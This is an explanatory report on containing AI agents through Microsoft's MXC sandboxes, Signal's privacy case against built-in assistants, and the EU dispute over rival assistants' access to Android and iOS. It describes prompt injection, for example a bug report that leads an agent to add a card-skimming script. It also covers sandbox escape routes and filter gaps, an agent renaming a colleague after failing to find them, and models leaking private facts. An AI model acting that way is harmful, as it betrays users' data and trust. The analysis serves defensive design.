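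These were goals in 2025, and Microsoft has met them only in part. Microsoft explained in June 2026 that when an agent runs in its own session, Windows assigns it either a local identity or one from Entra, Microsoft's identity service for organisations, and attributes everything the agent does there to that identity. Coding agents usually run in the user's own session and share the user's account. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes tagging these agents' processes and tokens so that investigators can pick them out. The same page describes Entra's part as still to come, and in October Microsoft was still promising it "soon".

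A good log would show that the sleeping employee didn't delete the files, but it wouldn't necessarily explain the deletion, because a record of file operations doesn't include the email that prompted the deletion. To find the cause, an investigator would also need the text the model had read, which may itself be private.

### How an execution container works

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) is an open-source library that any developer can use to contain code on Windows, Linux or macOS. Microsoft released a preview in June 2026 and the finished version on 7 October. A developer writes a policy listing the files, network addresses and parts of the desktop that a piece of code may use, and MXC translates the policy into restrictions that the operating system can enforce. The contained code cannot change the policy.

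The simplest version is process isolation, which runs code in a restricted process inside the user's own session. Holmwood traced the procedure in the preview's source code. For Microsoft's website example, on a PC without the newest Windows sandbox function, it runs roughly as follows.

1. The developer's policy allows the agent to read and write the folder of website source files, and only to read the server configuration.
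2. Windows creates a new identity for the container. To begin with, this identity can reach almost nothing.
3. MXC adds an entry for the identity to the access list of each file or folder in the policy. The entry on the source folder allows reading, writing and deleting. The entry on the configuration allows reading but no changes.
4. Windows creates the agent's process but holds it still. MXC attaches further limits, for instance on the clipboard and on simulated keystrokes, and only then lets the process run.
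5. The agent reads the configuration and tries to save a change to it. Windows finds no entry that lets this identity write to the file, and refuses.

The check does not depend on whether the agent misjudged the task or followed a hostile instruction. On newer versions of Windows, MXC passes the whole policy to the system in one call. The older method is messier because MXC has to remove its entries from the user's files afterwards, and Holmwood found a good deal of code that only cleans up after a crash.

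Session isolation goes further by running the agent under a separate Windows account, much as the agent workspace does. Holmwood points out that the agent then loses access to the user's profile, personal settings and stored secrets without anyone having to list them. Microsoft recommends session isolation for long jobs that run alongside the user's own work. The feature's first release supported only sessions without an interactive desktop, so it didn't suit an agent that needs to see the screen and click.

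Both methods share one kernel with everything else on the PC, so a serious kernel bug could let an agent escape from either. A micro-virtual machine gives the agent its own small system on top of a hypervisor, the software layer that keeps virtual machines apart with help from the processor. The documented overhead is modest. According to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a page of one developer's working notes, the project's documentation says one such machine starts in about 100 milliseconds and uses about 100 megabytes of memory. Companies can also move the agent off the PC with Windows 365 for Agents, which runs it on a cloud computer that they can discard afterwards.

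The protection a container provides depends on its policy. According to Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026), a strict policy can block legitimate work and a loose one defeats the purpose of the sandbox. MXC therefore has an audit mode that runs a tool, records what it accesses and drafts a policy from the record. The sandbox is off during that run, so audit mode is safe only with trusted code. Because the draft is based on what the tool did, it may allow more than the tool needs, and someone still has to review it and remove the excess permissions.

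### Which containers are ready, and whether Microsoft will patch them

In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation for the project described process containers as the only stable type on Windows. Session isolation and micro-virtual machines required an experimental mode, and an August copy of the documentation still listed that requirement for session isolation. Coverage of the October release suggests that session isolation is no longer experimental. Spcnet.it and CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) both apply that label only to micro-virtual machines.

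| Container type on Windows | What separates the agent from the user | June 2026 | After the October 2026 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | A restricted identity in the user's own session | Stable | Stable, and the default |
| Session isolation | A separate account and session | Experimental | Listed by Spcnet.it without the experimental label |
| Micro-virtual machine | A small separate system on a hypervisor | Experimental | Experimental |

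Whether a feature is ready for use is separate from whether it is a security boundary. Microsoft's servicing criteria, its rules for which flaws deserve a security update, give particular weight to flaws that let an attacker cross a recognised boundary, so the company makes a practical commitment when it calls something a security boundary. It made that commitment for the agent workspace in October 2025, writing that the workspace rests on recognised security boundaries that it will defend under those criteria. Microsoft repeats the promise in its Windows security book.

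Microsoft initially said the opposite about MXC. In the June documentation, it warned developers not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary and acknowledged that some of the policies the software generated were too permissive. On Windows, the preview couldn't yet enforce a list of forbidden folders or restrict traffic to particular hosts. Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October, the day before the finished release. The developer's notes record that no container type changed at the same time, although by October the documentation described how process containers enforce forbidden folders.

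Removing a warning does not commit Microsoft to issuing patches. In its October announcement, Microsoft wrote that the containment environment "is designed to prevent" a forbidden change, which describes an intention. It is unclear whether Microsoft would treat an escape from an MXC container as a breach of a boundary, as it has said it would for the agent workspace. The developer's notes recommend treating MXC for now as protection against accidents, not against a determined attacker.

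The code gives that caution some support. A container can fail because the underlying Windows mechanism has a bug, or because MXC requests the wrong thing from it. Holmwood found the second kind of failure in the preview of session isolation. Sharing a folder with the agent also shared everything beneath it, so sharing a whole drive would have been catastrophic. Microsoft's engineers had added a filter that silently drops requests for the most dangerous locations. In their comments, they call it an emergency measure, say the proper fix belongs in Windows, and list several ways of writing a location that the filter doesn't recognise.

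There is little evidence of actual escapes. In a discussion of the October release on the forum Hacker News, one commenter claimed to have broken out of the sandbox but posted no evidence when others asked for it. Another had "approximately zero confidence" in the project, based on his impression that the documentation read like the output of a language model instructed to make everything work. Simon Willison raised the more concrete complaint that on macOS, MXC can't restrict an agent to named websites, even though Anthropic's sandbox does so using the same system features.

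In its June post, Microsoft cites research showing that language models are getting better at breaking out of sandboxes, and gives this as a reason for adding micro-virtual machines. It considers them well suited to agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted code, but hasn't finished them.

### Who has to use the containers

Microsoft argues for limits beneath every agent, but MXC contains an agent only if a developer adds the library, decides what goes inside a container and writes the policy. An agent whose developer skips these steps can still run on Windows with the user's token, as before. Spcnet.it lists GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Replit among the products that already support MXC, with Claude Code, Manus and Perplexity to follow. Malicious developers have no reason to adopt MXC, and careless ones have less reason than the mostly established companies behind these products,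 which have reputations to protect.

Even a product that uses MXC may run only part of its agent in a container. The developer decides whether the library isolates a single command, a plugin or the entire agent. Microsoft describes a typical coding agent as running in the user's session, while its tool calls and the code it executes can run inside containers. If the developer isolates the commands but leaves a built-in "read file" function outside, the model can call that function to request a private file, and the container does not restrict that call. Protection then depends on the developer's ordinary code sending every risky operation to the right place.

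Microsoft says that administrators will be able to require containment and set rules about files through Intune, its service for managing company PCs. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported in October that these policies would arrive "soon" and would cover the process containers of agents that have already adopted MXC. Employers could then override a developer's loose policy, but they would have to block agents that never adopted MXC by other means. Home users have no administrator to set these policies or block those agents.

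Android and iOS are stricter than Windows because they sandbox every third-party application, whether or not its developer wants that. Windows has decades of programs written to run with the user's full access, and compulsory containment would break many of them. Agents are new enough that Microsoft could have required containment for them from the start, but Windows would first need a reliable way to recognise an agent. The kernel can't distinguish an agent that isn't declared as one from any other program that opens files and uses the network.

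### Misuse of what the agent may reach

A container that works perfectly still leaves the agent free to misuse whatever the policy allows. In the website example, the agent can't edit the server configuration, but it can edit the website, because that is its job. A malicious instruction in a bug report could lead it to add a script that copies customers' card numbers to an attacker. The container would allow this because every change is in the folder the agent may write to, and the script would go live the next time the developer published the site.

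Read permission is also a risk, because configuration files often contain passwords and keys, and the policy lets the agent read this one. A ban on network access would keep the contents on the machine, but most coding agents need some access, if only to download software packages or reach a code-hosting service. If a service accepts uploads, the agent could send it a password as well as code.

The container has even less control over remote services. CodeReport Global points out that a sandbox can control which files and addresses a process reaches, but not what a signed-in account may change on GitHub or in a company's cloud. If the website's agent holds a key to the hosting company's control panel, it can change the production settings there even though the local copy of the configuration is read-only. From the PC, this looks like permitted traffic to a permitted address. The hosting company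 can prevent such changes by issuing a read-only key, but the developer has to ask for one.

Research that treats agents as if they were operating systems finds the same difficulty inside the agent. A container around one of the open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues examined would separate it from the rest of the PC, but inside the container, the user's trusted request would still mix with a stranger's untrusted email, alongside the permissions that the email might exploit. Splitting the work between two contained agents would help more. One could read the mail without being able to send anything, and the other could send messages without ever reading a stranger's text. But the second agent has to be told what to send, and if it takes a free-form summary from the first, that summary may include the stranger's words.

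AgentKernel, the proposal for a layer that assesses what an agent's actions mean, is meant to address this gap. In the website example, the layer would have to detect that a request to update the opening hours gave no reason to add a script to the payment page. This requires judging the purpose of an action, and the layer can judge wrongly or be deceived in the same way as the agent. The kernel's check on the configuration file doesn't have this weakness, because it compares an identity with a list. It can protect the file even when the model has been completely deceived, provided that the policy doesn't give the agent permission to change the file.

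## The case that built-in assistants undermine private applications

Containment blocks an agent from anything its policy doesn't allow, but makers of private applications also worry about permitted access. If a company has promised users that nobody else will read their messages, an assistant that reads them is a problem even when it has permission and the machine is working correctly.

The nonprofit behind the messenger Signal has argued this case forcefully. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, and its vice president for strategy and global affairs, Udbhav Tiwari, made it at length in *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a December 2025 talk at the 39th Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference. The talk drew on more than a year of work at Signal. Whittaker has also made the case in interviews and in an essay for The Economist. According to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots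 ‘are not your friends’*, the essay accused operating system makers of "hollowing out" Signal's ability to guarantee privacy.

### Where end-to-end encryption ends

A message from Alice to Bob passes through the messaging company's servers. With end-to-end encryption, Alice's phone scrambles the message before sending it, and only Bob's phone holds the secret key that unscrambles it. The company cannot read the message, and neither can a thief who breaks into its servers or a government that orders the company to hand it over.

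*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) defines end-to-end encryption strictly. Nobody except the sender and the intended recipients may learn anything about a message's content apart from its length. An outsider must not be able to tell which letter it begins with, or whether it contains a given word. A summary of the message, or a label marking it as happy or sad, is therefore protected content too. The guarantee doesn't cover who wrote to whom, or when.

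An encrypted message stays private only if the mathematics is sound, the application's code is correct, the device is secure, and the users take reasonable care. The recipient's phone must decrypt the message to display it, and the cryptography doesn't protect the decrypted copy. The operating system is responsible for keeping other programs from reading that copy.

### Signal's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

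1. End-to-end encryption protects a message on its way between devices.
2. Once the message arrives, the application relies on the operating system to keep other programs from reading it.
3. An assistant with deep access reads it there, as plain text.
4. The application therefore can't keep its promise that only the sender and recipient will see the message, however good its cryptography is.

The first two premises are standard security engineering. In the talk, which Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup* transcribes, Whittaker said application developers "have no choice but to trust the OS". She thinks this trust was more or less safe for about fifty years because an operating system was a set of tools that developers and users could direct. Tiwari and Whittaker call the separation between applications and the system a blood-brain barrier, and they think agents break it.

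The third premise is true of some designs and false of others. An assistant that works only through declared actions can't read Signal's messages if Signal declares no actions. Whittaker answers that commercial pressure favors broader access, because an agent becomes more useful as it sees more. In a Bloomberg interview that The Next Web reported, she cited a prediction by Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, that Copilot could do a family's Christmas shopping by following the group chat to learn who wants what. She said this would require access to her credit card, browser, home address, calendar and Signal messages, and the ability to write to her siblings in her name. For Signal, she said, this would be "a kind of a backdoor".

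Signal's promise always depended on a secure device, so the conclusion needs a small correction. Techlore describes an iPhone bug, unrelated to any assistant, that kept the text of notifications after Signal had deleted the messages, which let police recover it with forensic tools. Apple treated this as a defect and fixed it in iOS 26.4.2. The sound part of Signal's argument seems to be that an assistant that reads messages exposes them by design, even on a device with no bug or malware.

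The case is strongest from the sender's side. When Alice messages Bob, he may have turned on an assistant, but she hasn't agreed to it and usually can't tell. The problem is worse in groups, where each member's privacy depends on everyone else's settings. If each of twenty members independently has a one in ten chance of running such an assistant, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

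### Three complaints that need separating

Critics of built-in assistants often treat three complaints as one: that the assistant is a new target for attackers, that it sends message content to a company, and that the platform owner has overridden the developer's decision. A design can have one of these problems without the others.

Recall, Microsoft's searchable record of the screen, processes its screenshots on the PC, so by design it doesn't send the user's chats to Microsoft. But messages that Signal would have deleted can survive in Recall, which makes the record a target for attackers. Recall also overrides the developer. Whittaker said in *Signal's President Meredith Whittaker on Backdoors and AI* that capturing Signal's window violated the "contract between Signal and the person using it". Microsoft later made Recall opt-in for users, but it didn't ask developers before including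 their applications, and Signal had to block the captures with a workaround.

Siri gave nearly the opposite result when Magid (2025), in *AppleStorm*, intercepted its network traffic on a Mac and asked it to send a WhatsApp message. Siri sent the text and the recipient's phone number to Apple servers other than the Private Cloud Compute servers that Apple had built for private processing. The message still reached WhatsApp when Magid blocked the connection to Apple, so Siri didn't need to send Apple this data to deliver it. Apple had no access to messages typed in WhatsApp without Siri.

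In this case the content did go to a company, but WhatsApp had chosen to support Siri, so Apple hadn't overridden WhatsApp's developer. Apple first acknowledged the problem and said it would work on a fix, then attributed the problem to how outside applications used its Siri toolkit. That explanation is hard to accept, because Magid saw the same behaviour with Apple's own iMessage and with a test application built from Apple's documentation. Magid's testing predates the new Siri, which may behave differently.

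The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, examined the phone features one by one. When a user has Gemini write and send a WhatsApp message, Google receives the text. By default, Google keeps the text indefinitely, may let human reviewers see it and uses it for training. If the user turns off saving this history, Google still stores the text for 72 hours. Apple says that models on the phone generate its notification summaries. Gemini can read WhatsApp and Signal notifications if the user allows it, but EFF couldn't determine from Google's documentation what leaves the phone when it does.

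| Design | New target for attackers? | Message content goes to a company? | Platform owner overrides the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on Windows | Yes, a stored record | Not by design | Yes |
| Siri sending a WhatsApp message, 2025 test | Little | Yes, to Apple | No, WhatsApp supports Siri |
| Gemini sending a WhatsApp message | Yes, if Google keeps the history | Yes, to Google | No, WhatsApp supports Gemini |
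| Apple's summaries of notifications | Little | No, according to Apple | Partly; the developer supplies the notification but not the summary |
| Gemini reading notifications | Yes | Unclear | Partly, for the same reason |
| Gemini operating an application's screen | Yes | Yes, if the model runs in the cloud | Yes, for applications on Google's list |

The complaint that assistants give attackers a new target applies most widely, including to agents that don't come from platform owners. In January 2026, CyberInsider reported that the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly had found hundreds of control panels for Clawdbot, an open-source agent, open to the public internet. One contained the credentials for linking a new device to its operator's Signal account. Anyone who found the panel could have paired a device and read the messages without attacking Signal's encryption. This is good evidence that an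 agent with access to a messenger becomes a way into the messenger, but it is weak evidence about Siri or Copilot because the operator's careless setup caused the exposure.

A model provider can also read a platform owner's own application. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* describes a plug-in OpenAI announced in August 2026 that lets ChatGPT read, draft and send messages in Apple's Messages application. It isn't clear whether Apple was involved. If it wasn't, Apple is in much the same position as Signal.

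### The arithmetic of long tasks

Whittaker also made an argument about reliability, which she called a detour from security and privacy, though one that gets the attention of venture capitalists. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a task requires *n* steps to all go right, the task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% per step, a ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time. Whittaker's example, a trip from Paris to Berlin in 30 steps, succeeds about 21% of the time.

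| Success per step | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

In the transcript, she then describes a system that fails 96 times in 100, which matches the 90% row rather than her 95% example.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that one error ruins the task, but agents can notice a mistake and try again. An agent that errs on 5% of steps but repairs four out of five errors effectively succeeds on 99% of steps, which raises its chance of finishing a 30-step task from 21% to 74%. Whittaker also cited a Carnegie Mellon test in which the best models failed 70% of simulated office tasks. Agents have become much better at long tasks since then, so the figure is a poor guide to current products.

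The calculation is more useful for private messages if it counts only irreversible errors. An agent that picks the wrong train can usually search again, but it can't undo the disclosure once the wrong group has read a confidential message. In the Carnegie Mellon test, an agent that couldn't find a colleague in the staff database tried to rename another employee to match. If an assistant did the same in someone's contacts, every later message to that name could go to the wrong person.

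### Which kinds of AI processing fit with encryption

Knodel and her colleagues, a group of cryptographers, AI researchers and lawyers, asked whether an AI model can process encrypted messages without breaking the guarantee that encryption provides. They concluded that the answer depends on where the model runs and who can use it afterwards.

A model that runs entirely on the user's device is compatible with end-to-end encryption because no third party handles the message, but a model on an ordinary server isn't, because the server receives plain text. In principle, fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted text without decrypting it, but Knodel and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate that this would cost about $5,000 per word for an average-sized language model. The practical option is trusted hardware, a sealed part of a server that is supposed to keep data hidden even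 from the server's owner. They consider this a real improvement on an ordinary server, but a different kind of protection from end-to-end encryption because it depends on how the hardware is designed and made. They object to any company calling it end-to-end encryption.

Training is stricter still. If a company trains a shared model on private messages, every answer the model gives to anyone depends partly on those messages. The paper concludes that this is incompatible with end-to-end encryption under any design. Its four recommendations are:

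- **Training:** don't use encrypted content to train shared models.
- **Processing:** use the device where possible. Elsewhere, let no third party see or use the content, and use it only to answer that user's request.
- **Disclosure:** don't advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if a third party uses message content by default.
- **Consent:** leave AI features off until the user turns them on.

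The paper applied these rules to Apple Intelligence as it stood in late 2024. The models that ran on the phone met them. Private Cloud Compute met the rule on training, but the paper didn't count its trusted hardware as end-to-end encryption. The optional link to ChatGPT broke the rule on processing, and also broke the rule on training if the user had signed in to an OpenAI account that allowed training.

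These findings support Signal's argument about cloud assistants, but not about all assistants. The paper treats Bob's phone as part of his end of the conversation, so a model that summarises his messages on the phone and sends nothing out leaves the encryption intact. However, the paper mainly covers models that give answers and has much less on agents that take actions.

### What Signal wants changed

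Tiwari and Whittaker offered the congress three "tourniquets" to limit the damage for now, without claiming to have a solution. First, platform owners should stop reckless releases, such as plain-text databases that malware can read. Second, agents should stay out of an application unless its developer has explicitly let them in. Third, the system should show users what an agent is doing as it happens, in a log with lines such as "agent captured screen", backed by proper technical documentation for developers.

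The talk's published summary words the second demand differently, asking the system to keep agents out of applications that developers mark as sensitive. The summary also asks for separate user controls for each application and legal protection for researchers who attack these systems. If a clinic's developers had never heard of the setting, their patient portal would be open to agents under the summary's version, but closed until they acted under the talk's version. Whittaker gave a good reason to prefer the talk's version. Signal noticed Recall quickly because it was already looking for this kind of problem, and might otherwise have taken the feature for one more item in a large Windows update.

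EFF wants users to control a similar switch through a permission for each application, like the one for location. It also wants a mode that keeps all AI processing on the device, which Samsung already offers. If a user wants the assistant's help with Signal messages and Signal refuses, EFF's switch would let the user go ahead, while Signal's would let the developer prevent it.

### How far the replies reach

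One correct reply is that the operating system could always read the screen, so assistants don't give Microsoft or Apple a power they lacked. This also weakens Signal's own demands, since only the platform owner can enforce an exclusion, and one intent on spying could ignore it. But most people who trust Microsoft not to spy on them are relying on it to leave their messages alone, even though it could read them. An assistant that reads messages, stores the results and passes them to a model adds risks even if the platform owner behaves well, because outsiders could steal the stored data or manipulate the assistant.

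Others point out that people are entitled to share their own messages. Freedom of the Press Foundation calls the ChatGPT plug-in "a human trust problem" more than a technical one, because a contact could always take screenshots and store them anywhere. Meta similarly told Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*, that the AI in its messengers can't read messages unless someone explicitly sends them to it.

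This reply works well for a single deliberate act. If Bob pastes a message into a chatbot, he may have let Alice down, but Signal has kept its promise. Knodel and colleagues accept that, but distinguish it from a built-in feature that does the same thing routinely. In the 2025 revision of their paper, they add that a friend has to decide to show someone a letter, whereas a company can set a phone to pass messages on without the owner doing anything. The reply therefore applies less well to an assistant with standing access, and hardly at all to one whose access is on by default. It still counts against giving developers an absolute veto, because a person who understands the risk and wants help reading a long group chat has a reasonable claim to get it.

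The remaining reply is that local processing may disclose nothing. It has some support even from a critic of cloud processing. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a post by the writer of an ACLU article with the same title, calls running the AI on one's own machine the baseline for privacy. If a model only summarises messages for the phone's owner, the reply fully answers the complaint about sending content to a company, but Recall shows that it doesn't answer the other two complaints. Whittaker also objects that the most capable models are too large for a phone or laptop, so an assistant that starts on the device may send harder requests to a server.

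Local processing also stops protecting a message once the assistant acts on it. Green (2026), in *The future of Siri*, imagines an agent arranging a business dinner for six. From private messages it learns that Mike is allergic to Szechuan pepper and is having an affair. To find a restaurant, it has to query an outside search service and choose which facts to include. The model could run on perfectly private hardware and still send too many facts. A reader objected that Siri's models have no direct access to the public internet and use an index that Apple maintains, but gave no sources. Even if that is right, a booking or an invitation has to reach someone outside the phone.

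Models do not reliably withhold personal facts that a task doesn't require. Schneier's *Entries Tagged "AI"* quotes a study called CIMemories, which gave models invented personal profiles and tasks that called for some of the facts but not others. As the number of tasks rose from one to 40, the share of facts that GPT-5, a 2025 model, had disclosed inappropriately rose from 0.1% to 9.6%. Repeating the same prompt five times brought it to 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts on different runs. Telling models to respect privacy made them share everything or nothing. Newer models may do better, but the hardware that runs a model, whether in a phone or a data center, cannot determine whether a restaurant search should include Mike's affair.

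## The dispute over whether rival assistants should get the same access

Signal wants built-in assistants to have less access to other applications, while the makers of rival assistants want the same access for themselves. An assistant downloaded from an app store can't operate other applications the way Siri or Gemini can. In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) gives these makers a legal claim to that access. Apple has responded by keeping the new Siri, which it calls Siri AI, off European iPhones and iPads. Google had already launched Gemini there and is now fighting a binding order to open Android.

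### What Article 6(7) requires

The DMA applies to gatekeepers, companies whose large platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which products the law covers. It designated Android in September 2023, and Google has had to comply since March 2024, according to the Commission's press release *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The Commission has also designated iOS and iPadOS but not macOS, as Fortune (2024) noted when Apple first held back AI features in Europe.

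Under Article 6(7), if a gatekeeper's own services use a hardware or software feature that its designated operating system controls, the gatekeeper must let other companies' services use it just as effectively and free of charge. The law's term for this is interoperability. So if Gemini can open a supermarket's application in the background and fill a basket, Google has to let rival assistants do the same.

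Economists at Bruegel (2026), a think tank in Brussels, argue that rivals need operating-system access equivalent to the gatekeeper's, and that ordinary antitrust cases can take a decade to produce a remedy. By then, the assistant that came with the phone could have won the market.

The article lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to stop interoperability from compromising the integrity of its operating system, assistant or other features, as long as it justifies them. The scope of this safeguard depends largely on what "integrity" means. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, the Commission read the word narrowly in a March 2025 decision about connecting other companies' devices to iPhones. The Commission wrote that legislators had considered cybersecurity and the protection of users' data as justifications but rejected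 both in favour of integrity alone. It added that a gatekeeper couldn't turn third parties away merely because they weren't the gatekeeper.

On that reading, the stolen sign-in code in the mail example is hard to classify. The kernel worked properly and no system file changed, so the operating system arguably kept its integrity even though the phone's owner lost a code. A platform owner that refused access to an easily fooled assistant would be protecting the user's security, a ground the Commission had excluded. In its May 2026 response to the Commission's draft measures for Android, Apple (2026) complained that such a narrow reading made the safeguard "practically meaningless".

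### Apple's Trusted System Agent

Apple announced on 8 June 2026, in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), that users in the EU would not get Siri AI on iPhones or iPads with that year's software. They would not get it on Apple Watches either, which need a paired iPhone that has it, but would get it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. Apple argued that launching Siri AI on the iPhone would immediately oblige it to let any virtual assistant read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any application, without the protections it considers essential.

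Apple had offered an alternative called the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary through which other assistants could use the same features as Siri AI. Apple asked to launch Siri AI in the EU while it rolled out the intermediary over 18 months. The Commission refused and, by Apple's account, accepted none of the company's proposals.

Apple has not published a technical description of the Trusted System Agent, as John Gruber pointed out in *European Commission* (2026) on the Apple blog Daring Fireball. The closest thing to one is a paragraph in Apple's May response, which proposes an "AI-native trusted OS agent" that would carry out requests from other assistants. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to text a friend the time of Friday's flight. If ChatGPT had Siri's access, it could search the mail, read the results and send the message itself. With an intermediary, ChatGPT would presumably pass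 the request to Apple's agent, which would carry it out.

1. ChatGPT sends the system's agent a request to find the flight time and text it to the friend.
2. The system's agent searches the mail. ChatGPT never sees the mailbox.
3. The system's agent compares the request with what the user asked for, and may ask the user to confirm.
4. The system's agent sends the message and tells ChatGPT that it has done so.

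This has a security advantage because OpenAI would receive much less of the user's mail, and Apple could apply one set of limits to every assistant. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) also describes the proposal as a way to limit the data that assistants could access. But elsewhere in its May response, Apple calls for "deterministic" safeguards, which always give the same answer to the same request, and an agent built on a language model doesn't normally work that way. The agent would read the same hostile emails that ChatGPT would otherwise have read, and they could steer it too.

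The commercial effect is easier to predict. ChatGPT could do only what Apple's agent understood and allowed. Apple argues that rivals could then compete on the quality of their AI instead of on privileged access. That may be true of planning a trip, but it is less true of finding the right email, because Apple's agent would do the searching. Every request a rival assistant made on the phone would also pass through Apple's software. The 18 months could also have given Siri a long head start, which is hard to reconcile with a law about equal access.

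Two days after Apple's announcement, TechNews' *DMA 法害 Siri AI 無法在歐盟推出* (2026) reported the Commission's reply that withholding Siri AI was Apple's own decision. The dispute was still going on in August, when Lefebvre's *Siri AI en Europe* (2026) contrasted Apple's repeated claim that the DMA prevented the launch with a Commission page that gave a quite different account.

Both statements can be true. The DMA allows Siri AI on a condition, and Apple chose not to launch it rather than meet that condition. Whether that was reasonable depends on how dangerous meeting the condition would be. The Commission has not issued a comparable decision about assistants on the iPhone, but it has described in detail what it expects of Android.

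### What Google has to open

The Android decision came from a specification proceeding, in which the European Commission sets out how a gatekeeper must meet an existing obligation. The Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* explains that it publishes draft measures within three months, invites comments, and adopts a final decision within six months of opening the case. The decision is binding, but the proceeding doesn't determine whether the gatekeeper has broken the law and can't itself lead to a fine. The Commission opened the Android case on 27 January 2026, published its draft on 27 April and adopted the decision on 16 July.

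The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must open to rival assistants. For five of them, Google may require a rival to obtain a certificate first. The Commission's reasoning is that about 60% of European mobile users have Android devices, and that Google reserves the most useful features on them almost entirely for Gemini.

| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant can do | Certificate? |
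|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button | Open from any screen and use what is on it | No |
| Invocation | Always-on hotword detection | Wake to its own spoken phrase, even with the display off | No |
| Context | Central access to stored application data | Search data that applications keep on the phone and have chosen to share | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Offer suggestions unprompted, using such things as screen contents and location | Yes |
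| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions | Structured integration | Call functions that applications have declared, for example through AppFunctions | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate applications in a separate window, as Gemini does through Computer Control | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
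| Resources | Android's on-device models | Use models such as Gemini Nano on equal terms with Google's services | No |
| Resources | Its own on-device models | Install and run them under the same conditions as Google's | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Access always requires the user's consent. An assistant also gets only the stored data and declared functions that an application's developer has chosen to share. Google, however, must offer access to its own Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone applications.

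Sources disagree about the number of features. The April draft had 13. Wolters Kluwer counts 12 of them in the final decision and says proactive suggestions were dropped, but the Commission's page includes those under context-aware intelligence. Access to Google's own applications was also a separate item in the draft. Wolters Kluwer counts it as a surviving feature that the Commission renamed and moved to the resources group, while the Commission's page places it under structured integration. Folding both items into others reduces the count from 13 to 11, so the lower number doesn't mean that Google keeps two features for itself. An earlier post on the Wolters Kluwer blog gave a figure of nine for the draft, but it counted features already present in Android.

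Google has to provide all this free of charge, on other manufacturers' Android devices as well as its own. It can't require a rival to be the phone's default assistant, and it can't make users go through extra steps. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, rivals must get it at the same time as Google's own services.

The Commission left the technical method largely to Google, which Wolters Kluwer considers a weakness. The draft often required a particular programming interface, which an outsider could call and test. The final text more often requires an outcome, so the Commission may have to run a rival assistant and Gemini side by side to check whether they get equal treatment. Google also has to publish fewer of its progress reports automatically than under the draft, which makes it harder for rivals to notice a problem and complain.

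According to the press release, European users will see the first benefits from July 2027. The legal deadline is the release of Android 18 or 1 August 2027, whichever comes first. Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake phrases at once.

### Who certifies a rival assistant

For the five restricted features, Google may set conditions on privacy, security and integrity. These must be objective and non-discriminatory, and Google can't add commercial conditions. It must publish draft terms for consultation by 1 February 2027, then publish the final terms and start accepting applications by 1 May. The assessment of each application may take no more than four weeks.

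An assistant's developer can apply to Google or an independent certifier. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves the independent certifiers, can revoke certificates, and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also suspend a certified assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that can immediately harm users. The analysis objects that the measures don't explain how strong that evidence must be, and that Google's automated detection of abusive applications has a record of false alarms.

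All of this is hard to reconcile with the March 2025 decision, in which the Commission wrote that a gatekeeper could not have discretion over which third parties benefit. Google will now help judge its own competitors on the features that matter most to them. Wolters Kluwer thinks the more likely explanation is that the Commission believes agents carry a different kind of risk from physical accessories. If so, the Commission has a point, because an agent, unlike a pair of headphones, can read an email from a stranger and act on it.

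The certificates also address part of Apple's objection. Apple complained in May that the draft would prevent "effective vetting" of applications requesting sensitive access, and the final decision allows vetting for five features. Daring Fireball still claimed after the decision that Google may apply no oversight to other companies' assistants, which is wrong for those five features.

A different design would have taken the judgement away from Google. In April 2026, EPICENTER's think-tank briefing *The DMA Compliance Trap* proposed giving all assistants the same access as an ordinary application and reserving deep access for those certified under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. This would remove the conflict of interest, but it would need a standard for distinguishing safe agents from unsafe ones. The European standard for securing AI published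 in December 2025 is a high-level baseline that, according to Google, doesn't yet address the particular threats to agents.

### Google's objections and its court case

Google criticized the decision the day it came out. *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported Google's warning that deep permissions for outside applications would bypass safety guardrails in the hardware. Two of Google's Android security executives, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), set out the objections in detail on 5 August in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. They welcomed the certificates but described three loopholes.

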